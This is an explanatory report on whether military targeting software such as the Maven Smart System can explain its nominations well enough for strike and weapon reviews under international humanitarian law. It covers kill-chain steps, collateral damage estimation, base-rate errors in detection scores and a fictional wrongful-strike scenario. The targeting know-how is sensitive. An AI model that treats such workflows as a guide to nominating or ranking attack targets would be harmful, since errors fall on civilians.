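# Explainable AI for Military Targeting: Decisions That Can Satisfy Rules of Engagement and Legal Review

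## What is a targeting system asked to explain, and to whom?

A targeting system is software that helps armed forces find, identify, rank or propose objects or people for attack, whether or not it controls a weapon. Explainable AI is the field of computer science that tries to show people how such software arrives at its outputs. Targeting systems need explaining because a person normally has to approve an attack, and commanders are accountable for attacks under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict.

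Such software is in daily use. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior research official at the US Defense Department, said that over 100,000 people used the department's main targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, up from about 50,000 in January. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said the platform had helped strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

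### One nomination, from sensor to strike

Militaries call the steps from noticing something to attacking it a kill chain. The steps in a common US version are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, split the chain into 28 functions. The check against orders on the use of force is the 21st, so a mistake in any of the first 20 can reach the checker as an established fact.

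In a planned campaign, much of this work happens weeks or months ahead. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), a commander first asks for options. Intelligence staff then build a database of thousands of possible targets, a specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Two more staffs then turn the result into a plan and then into orders.

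*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story by the campaign group Airwars, describes a single fast case. Airwars wrote it to show how these systems go wrong, so it is not evidence of how often they do, but its steps are concrete enough to follow.

Two neighbouring countries are at war. Software that looks for changes in satellite images flags twelve sites, among them a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks every phone that enters the site, and software intercepts and translates a text message sent from one of them. The translation contains the words "launching soon", but the analyst on shift cannot read the dialect and no translator is available to check it. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, which is the threshold for classing someone as a member.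 The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. A drone then films four people loading trucks. Its software labels the loads as boxes or crates and the people, from their size and gait, as military-aged males. The analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

That recommendation is a nomination, a proposal that something be considered for attack. Software has contributed at every step up to it. What ought to follow is a strike review, the legal check of one proposed attack, and this has its own vocabulary:

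- **Distinction** is the duty to attack only military objectives, and so to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
- **Precautions** are the feasible steps a force must take to verify its target and spare civilians, including calling the attack off if the target turns out not to be military.
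- **Rules of engagement (ROE)** are orders from a military authority that state when, where and against whom troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law.
- **Positive identification**, which ROE often demand, means in US usage a reasonable certainty that the object or person in view is a lawful military target.
- A **no-strike list** names places that planners have marked as protected, such as hospitals and schools.
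- A **collateral damage estimate** forecasts the civilian casualties and damage that a given weapon would cause at a given spot. It informs the proportionality judgement without settling it, because it contains nothing about what the attack is worth.

In the convoy story, someone has to check the no-strike list for the community centre and work out who else may be inside, since dozens of people visit each day. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. If it goes ahead, analysts study new imagery to assess what it hit. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes software for this last stage too, a version of Maven that can go through damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. An error in one damage assessment can therefore affect which targets are nominated next.

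A weapon review is a separate exercise. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to examine a new weapon, means or method of warfare before they use it. The reviewer examines the drone or the scoring software itself, rather than a
particular target such as a convoy, and assesses whether using it in the conditions the force intends could comply with the law.

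### Four meanings of "explanation"

Suppose the analyst's superior asks for an explanation of Christo's seven. The request could mean any of four things, and a system that can provide one may be no help with the others.

A request for an explanation could be a request for provenance, meaning where each fact came from, when, and how anyone or anything changed it. The fictional system provides this fairly well. It can show the telecoms register entry, the six calls to members of the opposing army in two weeks, and the cameras that placed Christo near an army base three times. It also keeps the original text beside the translation, though this is little help to someone who cannot read the original. Knowing which camera recorded the footage also does not establish whether the man in it is Christo.

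The superior may instead want the reasons for this one output. The system logs the evidence that went into the score, but not how much each item counted. The log therefore doesn't show whether Christo would have scored seven without the calls, or whether a cousin with the same friends but no interest in politics would have scored six. The analyst needs to know this to tell which item is worth checking in three minutes.

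The model's general behaviour also needs explaining, including how often a score of seven is right and for what sort of person it tends to be wrong. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 200 belong to the opposing army. If the software gives a score of seven or more to 90 per cent of the members and 5 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 180 members and 490 civilians. Only about one in four of the people flagged is a member, and no amount of detail about Christo's own calls and posts would reveal that.

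The last kind of explanation is the justification of a decision under a rule, and the system in the story provides almost nothing toward one. The score concerns Christo, but the strike would hit four people by a truck. No evidence connects them to him, "military-aged male" is not a legal category, and nobody has established what is in the boxes. A justification would have to include the rule, the facts that satisfy each part of it, and the parts that remain unproven. On these facts, it would show that the nomination should stop.

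### Who wants to know what

The operator, here the analyst, wants to know whether to pass a detection on. The analyst needs a brief explanation of the main reasons for the detection and a warning when the software is working in conditions where it performs poorly, such as with an unfamiliar dialect.

A commander must make the targeting decision and answer for it. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Commanders therefore need to know what evidence they are relying on, how strong it is, and what they would lose by waiting for better evidence.

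The legal adviser tests the facts against the rules. An essay in War on the Rocks describes how British targeting doctrine divides the work between a legal adviser, who considers whether the force could strike in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser, who considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still wreck ceasefire talks or split a coalition. A confidence figure is of limited use to the legal adviser unless it is tied to a fact that a rule requires.

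A weapon reviewer works before there is any target, so benefits most from information about the system's general behaviour, such as test results, known failures and test conditions. An investigator works after the strike and tries to establish what people saw and assumed at the time. The War on the Rocks essay cites the review of the mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the human analysts saw and assumed, and argues that learning from a strike in this way would be impossible if a system nominated targets "by a route no one can follow". Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer on the staff of the US military's top officer, told Lyngaas that an investigator would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output within it.

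All of them work under time pressure, though the published figures on this need care. The War on the Rocks essay divides a day of 1,000 strikes into about 86 seconds per decision, but this assumes that one person makes the decisions in turn, whereas staffs work in parallel and prepare many targets in advance. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a claim by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven, that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, where 50 people once needed two weeks. That is about 14 seconds per strike. The figure comes from a vendor and covers planning, not review, but if it is roughly right, the planner cannot be reading much of an explanation.

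### Written rules and learned behaviour

How much a system can explain depends a good deal on how it works. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote to facts that people recorded. If a rule reads "a site on the no-strike list may not go forward without clearance", and the community centre is on the list, the system blocks the nomination and can display the rule and the list entry that blocked it. But it can display the right rule while relying on a record of the building that is ten years out of date, and it cannot recognise a truck in a photograph.

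Developers train a learned model by showing it many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like, so there is no written rule to display afterwards. Johnson and colleagues relay a summary from the US defence research agency DARPA, which says that older rule-based systems could reason but not learn, while later statistical systems can perceive and learn but are limited in their reasoning.

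Real systems combine written rules with learned models, and the mixture can mislead. In the Airwars story, anyone can read the rule that "seven or above counts as a member", but Christo's score of seven comes from a learned model. An operator who asks why the system classed him as a member can get a true and clear answer, that he reached the threshold, without learning why the model gave him that score.

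Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, calls models that cannot justify their targeting solutions "a legal showstopper", because commanders are directly responsible for compliance. This is one practitioner's opinion, and he assumes that because commanders must have reasons, the software must supply them.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone video automatically. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It draws on official demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

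The platform puts many feeds on one map; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Learned vision models find possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, and a yellow box appears around each. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Stanley demonstrated the next steps at a Palantir event in March 2026, according to Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript and summary. The user moves a detection with three clicks onto a board whose columns track each target's progress. The software then ranks the available aircraft or units by criteria such as time to target, fuel and munitions. The user picks one, orders the strike and later records the damage.

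The display gives reasons for the choice of weapon, but neither CSIS nor the transcript describes anything comparable for the yellow box, such as the features that led the model to draw it or how often it is wrong in similar terrain. Classified versions may show more. CSIS also says Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, and cites exercises in which a cell of about 20 people matched one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison measures staffing and pace, and CSIS gives no error rate.

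Maven also includes a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions in prose. According to CSIS, the model lets users question the data in plain language and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. For most of the Iran war, this model was Anthropic's Claude. Claude's role is less certain than much of the coverage implies.

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said on 11 March 2026 that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions. He did not name any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Stanley has linked Maven to the 13,000 targets.

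The stronger claims about Claude come from unnamed sources. The Washington Post, as quoted on the blog skybrian-links, cited two people who said that Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, unnamed sources told the BBC that imagery passed from Maven to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, instead describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other components and does not itself recommend targets.

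If a user types a request for missile sites in order of priority and gets back a ranked list, the user will say that Claude suggested the targets, even if an older database search produced the list and Claude only phrased it. The difference is large for anyone who wants an explanation, because the reasons for the ranking could lie either in a query that an engineer can rerun or inside a language model. The public sources do not settle whether Claude or a database search produces the ranking.

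MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, as a spokesperson confirmed in October 2026. This followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sankar says that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have replaced Claude. Whatever testers had learned about Claude's typical errors does not carry over to these models.

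## Does the law require an explanation?

No international humanitarian law treaty expressly requires targeting software to explain its outputs, including Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which contains most of the modern treaty rules on attacks. The treaties regulate what people decide and do, whatever tools they use. Any duty to explain would have to follow from the duties the treaties place on people, on the ground that a commander cannot carry them out without knowing why the software nominated a target.

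### Duties that seem to need reasons

Article 57 of the Protocol requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Britain interprets "feasible" as whatever is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, so a staff preparing a target list weeks ahead must check more than a patrol under fire. According to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), commanders may rely on information that others supply, but they must make "a serious check of its accuracy" and request more information if they have even slight doubt.

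Verifying a claim requires evidence other than the claim itself. Suppose that Christo's score of seven, in the Airwars story, was based largely on the translated text message. If the commander asks a second analyst, who reads the same machine translation, the second opinion adds no independent evidence. To tell whether another source is independent, the commander has to know what the score was based on. This is the most direct argument that Article 57 implies a duty to explain. But it only supports a duty to describe the evidence behind the nomination, which a force might be able to do without knowing much about how the model works.

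Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for places normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. Britain applies the presumption about people only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Under either interpretation, the commander must be able to notice doubt, and a score without an explanation can hide it. An analyst who learns that a score of seven depends on an unchecked translation has a reason for doubt that the score alone does not provide.

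Lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of the reasonable commander, which is what a sensible person in the same position would have concluded from the information available at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, described such a person as "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who never learned that the translation was unreliable can argue that the information was not available. But if one question would have revealed the problem, a court could find it unreasonable not to have asked. If the system cannot explain its output, asking achieves nothing and the commander has a better excuse. This is a good argument for making the state deal with the problem before it buys the system.

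In *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, finds a need for reasons in each of the main targeting rules. He thinks AI has most promise for distinction, at least where membership of an armed force settles whether a person may be targeted. He is more doubtful about civilians who lose their protection by taking direct part in the fighting, because the law has no agreed definition of direct participation and US naval guidance calls for troops to make an "honest determination" based on all the relevant facts.

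Proportionality troubles him more. Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If software has already weighed that advantage against civilian harm, in a way nobody can see, the commander has lost control of a judgement that the law leaves to people. This objection applies only if the software does the weighing. If it just forecasts casualties, as a collateral damage estimate does, the commander needs only to know how good the forecast is.

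### The American position

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so these articles do not bind it as treaty law. It does accept duties of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and its Law of War Manual requires decision-makers to judge in good faith on the information available to them at the time.

According to earlier versions of the US manual, customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains no presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. A July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The argument for an implied duty to explain therefore applies to American forces in much the same way, though a US lawyer would start with the manual instead of Article 57.

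### The argument from foreseeability

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, base their argument on the wording of the proportionality rule, which compares the civilian harm that "may be expected" with the military advantage "anticipated". A commander who cannot foresee how a weapon will behave cannot properly estimate either.

Kwik and Van Engers trace this problem from a weapon's adoption to its use. Before a force adopts a weapon, the state has to satisfy itself that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians in the conditions where it will operate. Developers can measure an opaque model's performance in tests, but find it hard to guarantee the same performance on unfamiliar inputs. When using the weapon, the commander needs to know how changes in the surroundings, including enemy countermeasures, might affect it. Kwik and Van Engers cite the US Patriot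 air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them either.

After an unlawful strike, the state has to prevent a repeat and, for the gravest violations, prosecute those responsible. Opacity in the system can make it harder to prosecute the user. Kwik and Van Engers draw a comparison with Michael Coscia, an American trader convicted over software that placed fake orders to move prices. The court relied on testimony that he had asked programmers to build it for that purpose. Had he asked only for profit, and had the software learned to place fake orders by itself, prosecutors would have struggled to prove intent. A commander whose weapon learned an unlawful pattern could also argue that they had not intended it.

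They accept that IHL does not explicitly ban opaque AI and that opacity comes in degrees. They object only to weapons that offer no interpretability at all, which they say could make several duties difficult or impossible to fulfil. They also consider it unrealistic to expect a commander to analyse an algorithm in the field. Instead, they want the commander to have a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will respond, based on earlier work by developers and testers.

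That leaves open whether the law requires an explanation or only a good prediction. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treats these as separate requirements. An AI system should do what people expect, and it should do so for intelligible reasons. A system can meet either requirement without the other, since engineers may understand every line of a program that still surprises them in a new setting, and an opaque classifier may behave consistently. Holland Michel also points out that some tasks make a system's behavior partly unpredictable, however reliable the system is. Someone who sends a drone to map a network of tunnels cannot know what it will encounter, and so cannot know exactly what it will do.

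### The case for tested reliability

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that predictability is what users need. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) answers the tunnel example by pointing out that a commander doesn't know what soldiers will find either. The commander does have a fair idea of what they would do in a given situation, and that is enough to send them.

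Many existing weapons already work on this basis. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals that radar stations emit, usually without any AI. Its users have to know when it works and when it doesn't, but they can learn this in training without becoming engineers. Wood accepts that knowing the reasons for a system's output helps designers correct faults. For the people who deploy a system, he puts more weight on long practice with that particular system, which he compares to the way handlers train with military animals.

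Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. A short one may leave out the factor that caused the mistake, while a full one may take too long to read in combat. Having explanations could also persuade a force that anyone with general training can operate any system. How people respond to explanations is an empirical question. Even if Wood is wrong about it, a commander who can reliably predict a weapon's behaviour has the foresight that the legal rule of proportionality requires.

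The comparison with people has limits. Kwik and Van Engers observe that soldiers often judge intuitively whether someone approaching them is a threat, and may be unable to say how they knew. But planned strikes don't normally rest on one person's unexplained intuition. US intelligence standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, express their uncertainty and consider alternatives. A force that exempted software from all these requirements would hold it to a lower standard than a junior analyst.

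The comparison with instruments is stronger. An officer can rely on a laser rangefinder without explaining its physics because technicians have checked its readings against known distances. To check a model that scores people as likely fighters, testers need a large group of people whose allegiance they already know and who resemble the people the model will score in the next war. Such a group may be very hard to find. Wood's argument is strongest for weapons that respond to a physical signal, and it weakens as the target's status depends more on what a person has done or intends to do.

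### A weapon that engages

When a missile flies beyond radio contact and selects its own target, nobody can read an explanation between launch and impact. The commander has to carry out the legal duties at launch, by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to release the missile, and so needs to know how it behaves in those conditions. Wood nearly agrees with Kwik and Van Engers on this.

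It is less clear whether tests alone can provide that knowledge. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for the Royal Air Force, warns that a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic later with disastrous results. Suppose the rocket launchers in a developer's photographs always stand on bare earth. The model may learn to detect bare earth, pass every test drawn from the same collection, and then mistake a tractor in a ploughed field for a launcher. Engineers who could see which features the model relied on might catch this. A tester might also catch it by including tractors in ploughed fields, but would first have to think of that case.

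An opaque weapon can therefore be lawful where tests cover the conditions of use well. Tests come close to doing this for a ship's last-ditch missile defence, which responds mainly to the speed and heading of incoming objects. They fall well short for a weapon that looks for vehicles in a crowded town, so the state has much more need of some insight into that model's reasons. IHL does not specify how well a weapon must perform in tests. Kwik and Van Engers note that it has never demanded perfect accuracy, and Boothby predicts in a Lieber Institute essay that states will treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with thresholds that depend on a system's purpose and how bad its mistakes would be.

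Boothby also warns against expecting too much restraint from a strict reading of the law. He expects a state fighting for survival to vigorously pursue an unexplainable weapon if it gives the state a large advantage.

### Software that advises

When a system nominates a target, a person has at least some opportunity to ask why, so Wood's objection that nobody is there to read the answer no longer applies. Nomination also falls outside Kwik and Van Engers's analysis, which mainly concerns physical weapons and sets aside purely digital decision-support systems.

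Reliability figures still matter a great deal. In the hypothetical town described earlier, only about one flagged person in four belonged to the opposing army. That alone should trigger the presumption of civilian status, and nobody needs to know how the model works to see this. For the list to be 95 per cent right with the same 180 members on it, the software could wrongly flag only nine of the 9,800 civilians, instead of 490. The law does not set 95 per cent or any other figure as enough.

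Even this much better list would include nine civilians among its 189 names, with no indication of which names were theirs. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so a low overall error rate does not satisfy it if a feasible check would have exposed the mistake in a particular case.

The staff can check a target nomination without examining the model's reasoning. They can treat it like an anonymous tip to the police, as a reason to investigate further. If they then find enough independent evidence that the target is military, the strike may be lawful even if nobody learns why the software picked it. They do need to know which sources the software used, or they may mistake the same evidence for new confirmation. If the software's conclusion is the only evidence, the staff can verify only the reasons for it. A commander could not reasonably act without knowing those reasons unless very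 strong and relevant test results made up for their absence.

This is the most defensible version of the implied duty. It applies to the decision to attack, and covers the model only to the extent that the decision depends on it. A force can avoid needing an explainable model by doing more checking itself, but this takes time the software was meant to save. According to Sullivan's Lieber Institute article, Israeli officials credited a system known as the Gospel with raising the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Unless the number of people checking targets also rises, each target gets much less independent scrutiny, and the staff must rely more on what the software can show.

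Boothby argues that commanders may assume that the systems their state issues are lawful to use, within any limits set by the weapon review. He applies this to advisory software as well as autonomous weapons. The assumption protects a commander's decision to use a system, but it does not determine whether a given target is lawful.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could gradually decline as forces get used to limited human judgement and replace judgements about quality and context with probabilities. It calls for states to explain in their doctrine how they will maintain the existing standard. This risk is particularly relevant to the reasonable commander test, because if every staff accepts unexplained scores, accepting them may start to look reasonable.

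### What policy requires

Policy texts mention explanation more explicitly than the treaties do, but they rarely specify what an explanation must contain. The main US text on weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 version also calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, but it does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

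The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected. It can also cover software that finds or ranks targets if that software is part of such a weapon. A planning platform such as Maven, which does not fire weapons, appears to fall outside the directive's main requirements.

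The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply more widely. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A supplier could meet much of this requirement with thorough records of how it built and tested a model, and still be unable to tell an analyst why the model flagged a particular truck.

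Sullivan makes the same criticism of the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023. Its signatories commit to "transparent and auditable" data sources, procedures and documentation, which concern how people make a model, but the declaration does not mention explainability.

NATO's first AI strategy (2021) included "Explainability and Traceability" among its principles and required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The 2024 revision kept the principles but, according to Sullivan, added no goals for achieving explainability. He suggests that explainability lost emphasis because generative AI has succeeded without anyone fully understanding it, and because of a belief that models have to become less explainable to perform better.

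British policy is more specific in that it covers the outputs of AI systems as well as the systems themselves, which brings it closer to the analyst's question about the truck. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of both, and requires designers to build in the means of achieving this. But the policy also states that complete transparency is neither practicable nor desirable, and "appropriate" again leaves the ministry considerable discretion. JSP 936, a set of instructions issued in 2024, turns the principles into requirements for defence projects.

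Some of the looseness comes from vocabulary. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, points out that governments use "transparency" to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. A ministry that publishes test results can therefore call its system transparent while critics just as fairly call it a black box.

### The position in late 2026

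In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, in The Straits Times, carries Bloomberg's account. The doctrine describes a human initiating actions in current practice, and envisions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

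The doctrine also warns that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and their ROE, whatever automated tool they use, and that the military must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply any. None of the passages Bloomberg quotes requires the software to give reasons.

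Under the proposed change, a person would monitor a system that has already started to act instead of approving each nomination. That person could no longer refuse to act until someone answers a question, and would have to find a reason to stop the system, perhaps within seconds. The software would then be more like a weapon that engages targets than like an adviser, and much more would depend on what testers learned about it beforehand.

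A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until around September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the update has appeared. The provisions of Directive 3000.09 described above come from the 2023 text, and a new version could strengthen or drop the reference to explanation.

International talks have also moved slowly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants at a January 2026 consultation complained that the draft no longer contained previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according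 to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting.

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The members agreed instead that the experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

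A ban on unpredictable weapons would be closer to Wood's standard than to a duty to explain, since a well-tested black box might comply. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. If the final agreement keeps that description, it will not cover advisory software that only nominates targets for a person to approve.

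## What do the two legal reviews need to see?

A strike review depends on facts about one place at one time, which the lawyer may have only minutes to check. A weapon review can take months, and has to establish how the software behaves across many places and whether it will keep behaving that way.

### Six questions about one truck

A detector might flag a truck parked behind a bakery in a contested town. Before anyone approves an attack, the legal adviser has to know what the truck is, whether the enemy uses it for military purposes, which civilians are near it, what harm the attack would do, whether there is a less harmful option, and whether the ROE allow the attack.

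A targeting system could offer four kinds of explanation. A confidence score is a number that a learned model attaches to its label. A highlighted image marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. A source list shows where each fact came from. A proof trace lists the facts and rules that a rule-based system used to reach its conclusion. The next section explains how the system produces this trace.

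| Question | Evidence the adviser needs | Confidence score | Highlighted image | Source list | Proof trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Independent observations of this object | A reason to look further | Can expose a mistake | Shows whether the observations are independent | Shows which observations support the identification |
| Does the enemy use it? | Recent activity and other possible explanations for it | No | No | Shows the age and origin of reports | Yes, if someone has recorded the activity |
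| Which civilians are there now? | A fresh view of the site, and knowledge of who is out of sight | No | Only people in the picture | Shows how old the information is | Can block the nomination if the last check is too old |
| What harm would follow? | A collateral damage estimate and its assumptions | No | No | Shows where the inputs came from | Shows how the inputs led to the estimate, but not whether the harm is excessive |
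| Is there a less harmful option? | The options that staff considered, and why they rejected them | No | No | Rarely | Only for options that someone entered |
| Do the ROE allow it? | The current order, its limits and the required approval | No | No | Shows which order applies | Yes, where the conditions are factual |

Identifying the truck is not enough to show that it is a lawful target. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A bakery's truck can meet this test if it is carrying ammunition. A detector trained on military vehicles might give a very high score to an army ambulance carrying only the wounded, even though the ambulance cannot meet the test.

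A highlighted image helps most when it reveals a mistake. The adviser has a reason to doubt a label that depended on a tarpaulin lying beside the truck. But if the label depended on the truck's outline, the adviser still doesn't know whether the truck is military.

Proof traces can address more of the questions, but they are only as reliable as the records behind them. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because none of the databases that staff used to verify the target had the embassy's correct location. A rule-based check against those databases would have cleared the building as a target and produced a valid proof trace.

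Information about civilians goes out of date fastest. Cameras cannot show people under a roof, so staff often estimate the number inside from tables of how many people usually occupy that kind of building. The US method for estimating collateral damage, which NATO also uses, covers only the direct effects around the target. If the strike would also cut off a hospital's electricity, the adviser has to get evidence of that harm from another source.

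None of the four explanations helps much with alternatives. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of means and methods, and when several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Waiting until the bakery closes might spare everyone in the queue, but a system built to find trucks probably has no record of the bakery's opening hours.

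A proof trace works best for the ROE because many of their conditions are factual, such as an area, a time or the rank of the officer who must approve. Some conditions still need judgement. For example, if the order requires "hostile intent", the trace can show who decided it was present and on what evidence, but not whether they were right.

### Why a score is not a reason

Suppose there are 10,000 vehicles in and around the town, of which 100 are military. The detector finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 293 vehicles, 95 military and 198 civilian, so only 32 per cent of the flagged vehicles are military.

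The supplier could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 98 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent correctly, because 99 per cent of the vehicles are civilian.

The result also depends on the mix of vehicles in the supplier's test. In a test with 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, the same error rates would produce 95 correct flags and two wrong ones, so 98 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be military. If the developers matched the confidence scores to that test, a truck in the town with a score of 98 per cent could be much more likely to be civilian than military, and the adviser could not tell this from the score.

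A second observation can help a great deal if it is independent. Suppose another sensor detects military radio signals from 80 per cent of military vehicles and 1 per cent of civilian ones. Among the flagged vehicles, it would detect signals from 76 military vehicles and about two civilian ones, so about 97 per cent of vehicles with both kinds of evidence would be military. This assumes that civilian trucks that look military are no more likely than other civilian trucks to carry military radios. That assumption would be wrong if their owners had bought army surplus.

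If the staff instead ran a second image model trained on similar photographs, it might confirm 90 of the 95 military vehicles but also 150 of the 198 civilian ones. Only 38 per cent of the vehicles flagged by both models would be military. The two models would agree mostly because they misclassify the same trucks, and the adviser could see from a source list that both relied on the same picture.

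Even the 97 per cent figure concerns only what the truck is. The adviser would still need to know whether it is an ambulance, what it is doing behind the bakery, who is in the queue, what weapon the force would use, whether the attack could wait and who has authority to approve it.

Klonowska (2026) warns that confidence scores do not translate directly into legal doubt in *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners. Militaries have struggled to interpret the scores, and some have experimented with setting a threshold in advance so that users reject the system less often. In the example, a higher threshold might reduce the list to 70 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones. The list is better, but if the screen shows only the flagged vehicles, the adviser cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one. The adviser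 would need to know who chose the threshold and what error rate it produced in similar conditions.

### Who conducts a weapon review

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states party to Additional Protocol I. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct weapon reviews. Governments usually keep reviews secret, so the real number may be higher. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it to.

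Article 36 leaves each state to decide who conducts the review. Some have a standing committee, but a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser could do it. Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, doubts that commanders in the field would have the technical knowledge to review a complex AI system, or access to people who have it. Reviewers must understand how the developers trained and tested the system, though they don't have to be engineers.

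Sanders and Copeland argue in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that the traditional method of review is not sufficient for autonomous weapons and that reviewers will have to participate more in developing them. A lawyer who first sees the truck detector when it is ready to buy can reject it or restrict its use, but cannot easily get the developers to collect different training images.

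### Does advisory software count?

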